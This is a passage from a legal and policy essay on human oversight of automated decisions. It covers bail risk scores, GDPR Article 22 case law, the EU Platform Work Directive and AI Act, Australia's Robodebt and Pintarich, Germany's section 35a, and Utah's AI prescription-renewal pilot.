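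The best reply to Green is that people sometimes do correct a bad tool. In Dane County, removing the commissioners and following the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges put too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after someone in another, unrelated case of theirs was arrested for a violent crime while on release.

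Parole officers in Georgia may also have improved on their tool. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to the cutoff between two levels of supervision. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, 55% of parolees were arrested again within three years, against 62% when officers followed the recommendation. The paper uses the random assignment of officers to argue that the stricter overrides reduced rearrests. More lenient overrides had no significant effect, so they saved staff time with no apparent rise in rearrests. But closer supervision might have reduced reoffending for anyone, so these results don't show that officers were good at choosing whom to supervise more closely.

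These findings suggest giving reviewers a narrower task than reconsidering the whole decision. A court could tell judges which facts the score already includes and ask them to override it only for a stated reason that the score leaves out. It could ask for a provisional decision before revealing the score, as Reynolds formed his view of the arbitration before his assistant drafted the award. It could also show scores only where they help. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best such rule in Dane County would show scores only for defendants with high scores on every risk, but would reduce the error rate by just one percentage point. Letting only the best judges override the score is less practical, because Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the judges in the top 10%.

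Catherine Taylor needed someone to correct her record. That is a different task, because a person who removes a false conviction from a defendant's file improves the score without predicting anything.

Green would put the main responsibility on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then get public approval through a democratic process. Dane County came close to producing such evidence but did not wait for the results. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county would provide the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The final report, which found no benefit, came out four years later.

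Requiring evidence first also has a drawback, because the old system stays in use while the evidence is gathered. Nobody required courts to show that unaided judges predict well before trusting them with bail, and the New York study suggests that many judges do not.

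## The European rule against decisions made solely by machine

The bail commissioners in Dane County could ignore the score, but many people who apply for a loan, a job or a phone contract deal with a company where nobody looks at the score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, addresses this by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

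*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the principle to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle beyond the courts, and the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept it as Article 22.

### What Article 22 covers

The article applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position, as when a company cancels a contract or an agency refuses a benefit. Similarly significant effects are harder to define, but recital 71 of the regulation gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising falls outside the rule because its effects are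 too slight.

Companies have the most room to argue over the word "solely". In joint guidelines in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The loan officer with four minutes per file would probably not meet this standard.

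Data protection authorities read the "right not to be subject" as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed. The phrase could also mean that a company may automate its decisions until somebody objects, but that reading would protect people much less, because few applicants know whether a person or a program refused them.

### The exceptions and the safeguards

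The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may leave a decision entirely to a machine if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The machine may use data on health, ethnicity or other specially protected matters in such a decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

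Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on such laws.

The exceptions make Article 22 much weaker than a general right to a human decision. If one of them covers the baker's third bank, the bank may still refuse her overnight, and she has to ask for a person afterwards. This is close to the right to review that Huq examined. How much Article 22 restricts banks depends largely on the meaning of "necessary". On a strict reading, a bank that employs loan officers does not need to automate the decision, because one of them could make it.

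### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only gave information to its clients, who made the decisions themselves.

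If SCHUFA was right, she had nobody to ask. The lender had made a decision but did not know how the score came about, while SCHUFA knew but had decided nothing. A German administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision under Article 22. In its judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court reasoned as follows:

1. The regulation does not define "decision", and recital 71 uses the word broadly. It can therefore include the result of a calculation, such as a probability that someone will repay.
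2. SCHUFA produced that probability by automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
3. According to the German court, lenders drew strongly on the score, and a poor one led to refusal in almost every case. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though another company sent the refusal.
4. Treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the applicant's protection. Producing it is therefore an automated decision in its own right, and the agency needs one of the exceptions.

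The Court left the German judges to decide whether a national statute on credit scoring provided an exception. The judges had already expressed serious doubts that the statute was compatible with EU law.

The judgment makes it harder to avoid the rule by dividing a decision between two companies. The rule still applies to the agency if a bank employee signs the refusal but almost always follows the score. The agency's legal position therefore depends on how its clients use its scores, which it does not control and cannot easily observe. If two lenders bought the same score, and one treated it as decisive while the other treated it as a minor factor, the agency would be making a decision only for the first.

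It is also hard to prove that a lender relies heavily on a score. As in Dane County, agreement between the decisions and the scores is weak evidence of influence on its own, because the lender and the agency may both react to the same unpaid bills. A court would learn more by asking what else the lender looked at and how often it approved applicants with poor scores.

### What explanation the company owes

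Companies that make automated decisions must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated system had rated the customer's credit as insufficient.

The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

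With such an explanation, the baker might learn that the program would have approved her loan if her winter takings had been €4,000 higher. She could then tell the bank about the roadworks. The explanation is far more useful than a letter about an insufficient score, and it comes close to reason-giving because it identifies the facts that led to the refusal. But it does not show whether the bank was right to give one bad winter so much weight. And if several different changes would have altered the result, a company could choose to report the most innocent one.

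Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company cannot refuse to answer on this ground alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The customer may not see the secret, but somebody independent can examine it. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

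### Drivers dismissed by software

Some of the clearest disputes about the word "solely" involve ride-hailing companies. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber answered that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a specialist team in Kraków investigated before anyone lost an account. The district court accepted this explanation in 2021.

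The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and the drivers had been given no chance to tell their side. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, so the deactivations were solely automated and Uber had to explain them. In a parallel case against Ola, an Indian competitor, the court ordered the company to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about its drivers.

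The rulings are important mainly because they required the company to produce the evidence. A driver cannot know whether anyone in an office in Kraków thought about his case. Had the court required him to prove that nobody did, Uber would have won with a general description of its procedure, as it did in 2021.

The Dutch data protection authority later dealt with a simpler case, announcing a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber in August 2026. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the fine as the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and had permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. No human reviewed the deactivations, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo,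 2026). The authority's deputy chair said that they "should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. The rule seems to have changed the company's conduct, but the penalty came about four years after the last events. A fine goes to the state, so a driver who lost his income in 2019 would have to claim compensation separately.

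### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for people who work through apps. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The rule also protects the self-employed and, unlike Article 22, has no exception for contracts or consent. This is sensible because someone who depends on an app for income can hardly refuse its terms.

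The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must receive an answer within two weeks, and if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation. The staff who oversee the software need the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, because a reviewer who fears for her job has a strong reason to accept the software's decisions.

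However, the directive does not specify how long the human must consider each decision. A manager who receives 200 recommended dismissals in a morning could approve them all and claim to have made each decision herself. National courts could prevent this by asking for the evidence that the Amsterdam court wanted from Uber.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it is not yet clear how many did. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a driver in a state that missed the deadline would still have to rely mainly on Article 22 and existing national law.

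### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include most of those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help decide whom to dismiss. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stop it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias.

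The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to make or approve each decision. The main exception is remote identification of people from their faces or other bodily features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 while its program refuses applicants on its own, provided staff could intervene, but it would still need an exception under Article 22.

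Article 14 is open to Green's objection that such rules assume people can do the oversight they are given. Warning people about automation bias does not remove it, and the article does not require anyone to show that overseers catch a given share of errors. Testing for this would be a better guide to whether oversight works than checking for a stop button.

These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

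### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The delay was one part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Another part would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions "may be based solely on automated processing" in the three cases that were already exceptions.

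This rewording would have permitted automated decisions in the same three cases as before. The Commission's addition to the contract exception mattered more, because it would have let a company rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. The test would have been whether the bank needed to make a decision on the baker's loan, rather than whether it needed to automate that decision. Since a bank always needs to decide before it lends, the exception would have covered almost every loan application, leaving the baker with the safeguards that follow a decision.

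Member states resisted the Commission's proposal. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a draft from the Council of the European Union that seemed to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later Council draft, *Digital Omnibus* (21 May 2026), restored the "right not to be subject" wording, but one of its recitals appears to keep the Commission's point that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could take it.

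Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, so this one could loosen the meaning of "necessary" without changing the text of Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supported the reform, objected instead that the Council was cutting the legal text and lengthening the recitals, which would leave more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

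The Council had expected to agree its position in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the industry association AAVIT. It agreed its position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the agreed text's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The May draft is therefore good evidence of the direction the Council was taking on automated decisions, but not proof of what it agreed in October.

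The law has not changed yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which the two institutions will negotiate.

Another proposed amendment, which could matter as much in practice, would limit people's right to ask a company what data it holds on them. People usually discover automated decisions this way, as the woman in the SCHUFA case did. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse or charge for requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. A driver who wants evidence for a claim over his dismissal might then be refused or charged. In November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* summarised a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers'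 data rights. The May draft instead appears to require the company to show that the person's intention was abusive.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. The new rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell people about the decision, let them respond, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions, similar to the European ones, remain for specially protected data such as health records.

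The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. These regulations could produce clearer standards than years of litigation. A government keen on automation could also use them to require very little human involvement without passing a new Act.

The baker might notice little difference between the British and EU rules. A British bank could refuse her overnight without needing an exception, and an EU bank could probably do so under a generous reading of the contract exception. In both places she could then ask for a person to review the decision. The rules differ more for an organisation that has no contract with the person it assesses. SCHUFA had no contract with the woman it scored, so it needed her explicit consent or a valid law allowing the decision. Under the new British rules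 on automated decisions, a credit agency needs neither unless it uses specially protected data.

Under the European rule, a legislature must decide whether an agency may score people in this way. The British rule leaves that choice to the agency and relies on individuals to object afterwards, which many will not do, for the reasons Huq gave about who appeals. The British approach is more defensible where decisions are numerous and easy to reverse, because a ban would mostly add delay.

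### Whether a token signature is enough

Article 22 can give companies a reason to add a human who does very little. Suppose a lender's program refuses 900 applications a day. Two clerks could confirm them all, at about a minute each. If a regulator accepted this as human involvement, Article 22 would no longer apply to the lender's refusals. Applicants would then be worse off than if the lender had employed no clerks, because they would lose their Article 22 rights to contest the decision and have somebody reconsider it.

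Under the 2017 guidelines, token human review does not count, and the Amsterdam court refused to accept Uber's. But it is hard to tell whether a review was token. The refusal letter looks the same whether or not the clerk studied the file, and the Uber drivers needed years of litigation to establish what had happened to them.

California has written a more precise test into privacy rules that apply to automated decisions from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the program's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A regulator could check much of this from training records and the time spent on each file, and the clerks who have a minute for each application would almost certainly fail the test.

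Human review does not guarantee accuracy, as the bail studies showed. Article 22 is easier to defend as a way to correct mistakes in individual cases. If software flags two drivers for fraud because they use the same car, either can explain that they are brothers who work different shifts, information the software may have had no way to obtain.

A driver needs that opportunity just as much when a person has approved the dismissal. The rights to an explanation and to contest a decision would therefore protect people better if they depended on how seriously the decision affects them, whether or not a human took part. Article 86 of the AI Act goes some way towards this by entitling people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if a human made it. It does not add a right to have the decision changed. Extending the right to contest to decisions in which a human took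 part would cost companies more, since they would have to answer complaints about decisions their staff had properly considered. But a lender could no longer avoid challenges by paying two clerks to sign refusals.

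## Automated decisions by public authorities: Robodebt and the German rule

A public authority needs a legal basis for what it does to people, whereas a lender may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. When an authority automates its decisions, a court may therefore ask whether the program follows the statute and whether its output counts as a decision of the authority. Australian courts have considered both questions.

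### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the welfare agency, Centrelink, looked for past overpayments with a largely automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. In its typical form, it worked as follows:

1. A program compared the income that a person had reported to Centrelink with the yearly income that her employers had reported to the tax office.
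2. If the tax office's figure was higher, Centrelink asked her to confirm or explain it.
3. If she did not reply, or could not produce payslips, the program spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights.
4. The program recalculated her benefit from this average. Centrelink presumed that she owed the difference, and she had to repay it unless she could prove otherwise.

Suppose a shop assistant earns A$26,000 between July and December and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and receives A$550 a fortnight in benefits. To keep the sums simple, assume a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight with no reduction in benefits and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that.

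| January to June (13 fortnights) | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due in total | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but Centrelink demands A$5,850. The method is also inconsistent, because it moves half her wages out of the months when she was working but gives her no benefit for those months. To disprove the debt, she needs payslips from a former employer, perhaps several years later. Before the scheme, Centrelink's officers would normally have investigated the mismatch, and could have asked the employer themselves.

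### What the scheme cost and what the Royal Commission found

Over four and a half years the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one woman's debt unlawful, after the government conceded that averaged income alone could not show that she owed anything. In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on averaged income and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

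A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. A sealed chapter recommended referring several people for civil or criminal proceedings. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious doubts about the scheme's legality.

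### Which faults came from automation

Robodebt used no AI, although people often cite it as a warning about AI. Its central fault was a legal error. The statute made benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, but officials replaced that figure with an average and made the recipient disprove it. A clerk applying the same formula by hand would have charged the shop assistant the same A$5,850. Having an official sign each demand would not have helped her if the official had to use that formula.

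Automation made the error much more harmful. It removed the officer who might have noticed that the shop assistant had no job after December. It also let Centrelink increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, so the error affected hundreds of thousands of people before a court stopped it.

Individual challenges did little to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. Each ruling settled one person's debt and left the formula in place. This supports Huq's preference for auditing whole systems over individual objections. But an individual also brought the case in which the government finally conceded.

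### A letter that nobody had decided to send

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned whether a computer-generated letter was a decision at all, whereas in Robodebt nobody doubted that the government had made the demands. According to the judgments, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which the law allowed if, among other grounds, special circumstances made cancelling it "fair and reasonable".

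A tax officer discussed the request with Pintarich and then typed information into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated 8 December 2014, said the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January and described this sum as including interest. The officer had not read it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office refused to cancel most of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not decide again.

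All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act to express it. The officer had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but none about cancelling the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch between the outward act and the officer's conclusion would be rare.

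Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake, the tax office could not have disowned it by pointing to what the officer had meant. Kerr saw no difference when the mistake came from a template. He thought the majority's test was becoming outdated because departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and he said the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

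Kerr's test is better for people who deal with government, because they can read a letter but cannot know what an official was thinking. Asking whether a person had exercised his own judgment protected the parties in the arbitration cases from an arbitrator who had not, but a similar question in *Pintarich* protected the agency from its own letter, and the main evidence came from the agency's officer. The majority's best point is that public money is at stake, and a typing error should not cancel a third of a million dollars of interest. But Kerr's test would not make every error permanent, since an agency can sometimes treat a mistaken decision as invalid and make it again. The tax office chose not to argue this, and Pintarich asked too late to argue that the letter bound the office as a contract.

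The case is only limited authority on AI because no program had considered whether to cancel the interest, so the judges did not have to say what would follow if one had. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). If courts applied the majority's test to fully automated systems, they might tell a person refused a benefit that there was no decision to review. The majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue, which leaves courts room to avoid this result.

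### Statutes that treat a program's output as an official's decision

Parliament can settle the matter with a deeming provision, which requires courts to treat something as true for legal purposes. Kerr mentioned one in the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as a government agency's decision. Australian social security and migration laws contain similar provisions. These provisions work like the Nevada statute that deems an automated system to be driving, and they also give the person affected a public office to hold accountable.

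A deeming provision attributes a program's decision to an official, but it does not make the decision lawful. Social security law already had such a provision when Robodebt began, and the debts were still unlawful. The provision also does not ensure that anyone considered the case. If a statute requires an official to do what is fair and reasonable, and a program applies a fixed cutoff in her name, the law treats the result as her judgement even though nobody considered what was fair and reasonable.

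Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, advises departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. Senate committees examine whether a bill would automate decisions that involve discretion or evaluation, and whether the system would apply preset criteria inflexibly where each case should be decided on its merits. An earlier version of the note, *Automated decision-making* (2025), gives as examples of evaluative questions whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts.

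Parliament can still pass a bill that departs from this guidance and fails this scrutiny. The Royal Commission had recommended considering a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government agreed to consider a framework and consulted on it from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, it announced that the Attorney-General would lead the work (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

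On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when automation has determined an outcome, and would let humans override that outcome. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still developing its own safeguards, according to Chaney (2026). From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty requires privacy policies to include details of automated decision-making (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025).

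Meanwhile, a bill on the national disability insurance scheme seems to go the other way. According to FeedBagel's news summary, *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, it would explicitly allow automation of decisions that involve discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". The last phrase looks like a response to *Pintarich*, since Parliament can deem a program to have had any mental process a decision requires.

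### Section 35a and the limit of discretion

Germany's general rule on fully automated decisions by public authorities is Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017 according to Ludwigs and Velling. It lets an authority issue such a decision if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

In German law, an authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once a statute's conditions are met. Statutes usually signal this with the word "may". An authority has a margin of assessment when courts largely accept its view of whether a condition is met, as they do with an examiner's grade. A vague word in a statute does not create this margin if the courts decide for themselves what it means and whether it applies. For example, German authorities can close down a trader who is "unreliable", but courts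 review that finding in full. Section 35a would therefore not stop parliament from letting a program make that finding, whereas the Australian committees would probably treat it as evaluative.

Three ordinary decisions show how well the limit in section 35a works, although the section governs only one of them. The other two concern tax and fines, which have their own procedural codes.

A tax assessment fits the rule best. The law fixes the tax once the income and deductions are known, so two competent officials should reach the same figure. The tax code lets the authorities assess tax by computer alone, but it provides two ways of bringing in a person. *Rechtsmaschinen und Menschenrecht* (Britz 2019), a speech to law graduates by Gabriele Britz, then a judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, describes both. Taxpayers can use a field on the tax return to explain why an official should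 look at their case, and an official must then do so. A separate program also picks out suspicious returns for human checking. Waiving tax because it would be unfair to collect it is discretionary, however, so a person would have to decide a request like Pintarich's.

Under the logic of section 35a, a program could not issue a parking fine alone. Although a national schedule sets the standard amount, German law lets the authority decide whether to pursue a minor offence at all. This discretion protects a driver who stopped in a no-parking zone to help an injured cyclist. In nearly every other case, it leaves an official with a choice that she will hardly ever think about. An automatic fine with an easy way to reach a person, like the field on the tax return, would protect the helpful driver with much less work for officials.

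**A residence permit** may or may not be a matter of discretion. The authority "may" grant one in justified cases for a purpose the statute does not mention, which is clearly discretionary. But the foreign spouse of a German citizen living in Germany is entitled to a permit if the conditions are met. One condition is that the couple did not marry merely to obtain it. This is a question of fact that courts review in full, so section 35a would let parliament authorise a program to decide it. Yet deciding whether two people really share a life can require more judgement than most discretionary choices, and a wrong decision can separate them.

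The limit therefore blocks some trivial decisions and allows some serious ones. It would also have allowed Robodebt's central calculation, because a person's earnings in a given fortnight are a matter of fact. Another German rule would have protected the shop assistant better. It makes the authority responsible for establishing the facts and, if the authority automates its decisions, requires it to consider relevant information from the person that the program would not have found.

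### Whether the limit suits systems that can weigh reasons

When parliament adopted section 35a, the programs at issue followed fixed rules. An official with discretion must consider what is unusual about a case, which such programs cannot do. Britz traced this worry to the 1950s, when German lawyers seriously debated whether obeying a traffic light violated human dignity, partly because a light, unlike a police officer, could not respond to the situation on the road.

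This reason is much weaker than it was. A language model can read a taxpayer's letter about a long illness, compare it with earlier cases, and draft an argument for cancelling half the interest. It may do this badly, but its performance can be tested, and it would not be applying a rigid cutoff. If inflexibility were the only objection to automating discretion, the limit would have to be lifted once such systems performed well enough.

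Britz's own reason is democratic. In Germany, all state power must come from the people, through a chain that runs from parliament and its laws to the government and the officials who follow its instructions. She argued that this chain holds when people have fully specified how a program responds to every case, because the decisions are still theirs. A learning system that changes its own rules breaks the chain, so in her view it may select cases for officials but not make the final decision.

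Neither of her two descriptions fits the many current models that stop learning before an authority starts to use them. These models do not change their own rules, but nobody has specified how they will decide each case either. Her reasoning would probably exclude them, since no official chose the weight the model gives to an illness. The objection is that nobody fully specifies how officials will decide either. However, superiors can instruct, question and discipline officials, while a model can only be instructed and questioned.

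The way courts review decisions is a further reason for the limit. When the law allows only one correct result, a court can work out that result itself and replace a wrong decision. When an authority has discretion, a German court checks whether it stayed within its powers and considered the right things, but does not choose among the lawful outcomes. Whoever exercises the discretion therefore often makes the final decision on the merits. This is the best argument for leaving discretion to a person, and it would still hold if machines improved. It does not apply to the spouse's residence permit, where a court can correct the result, although the couple may have to live apart until it does.

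German governments already plan to loosen the rule. In the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, adopted in December 2025, the federal and state governments agreed to make it easier for authorities to use AI by the end of 2027. The federal government is to allow the use of AI unless a statute forbids it, and section 35a is among the provisions to be changed. A bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), left the section unchanged. The agenda leaves open whether the bar on automating discretion will remain. Even if it does, reversing the default would mean that parliament no longer had to consider each field before a program could make decisions there, and this is the requirement that could ensure that an official decides a case about a marriage.

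Austria is debating a similar step. Its government has proposed letting authorities issue written decisions without human approval, which is currently required. In its open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), the digital rights group epicenter.works called for clear limits on decisions made by AI.

One possible limit is to let a program make only favourable decisions. It could grant a permit or cancel interest in clear cases and pass every other case to an official, even where the law leaves her no discretion. Applicants with strong cases would get a quick answer, and nobody would lose a home or a livelihood without a person having considered the case. Wrongly generous decisions would cost public money, but the authority could control this by checking a random sample. A harder problem is that the official would know the program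 had approved none of the files on her desk, and automation bias could lead her to refuse them. To counter this, the authority could mix in some files that the program would have approved, without telling her which they were.

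## Medical treatment and insurance cover

American health law already comes close to letting machines make only favourable decisions. In Utah, a program can renew a patient's prescription but passes doubtful requests to a doctor. In California, an insurer's software may not refuse to cover treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. A mistaken renewal can injure the patient, whereas a mistaken approval by an insurer costs the insurer money.

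### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, where a state office can temporarily waive rules for AI trials. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. They cover about 190 common drugs, including pills for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, birth control and blood thinners. They exclude controlled substances, and the program may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A renewal works as follows:

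1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The program checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent lab tests.
4. If medical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a doctor.

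The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. But if the program can't read the label or match the name, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support, so it can in effect refuse some patients without a doctor being involved.

Under the contract for Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, a doctor must approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal after it goes out, and from then on they check 5–10% each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% in the second phase, although the contract requires checks on all renewals in that phase.

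In May, Utah published results from the program's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. For every 100 requests, the program therefore recommended six or seven renewals that doctors would not yet have approved and made about nine referrals that they thought unnecessary.

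Fierce Healthcare also gives a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. They also relied on the information the program had gathered, so they could miss a problem it had never asked about. The program does not require the patient's full health record, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether it should.

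Agreement between a program and its reviewers is weak evidence about patients' health. About three months into the pilot, Utah had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

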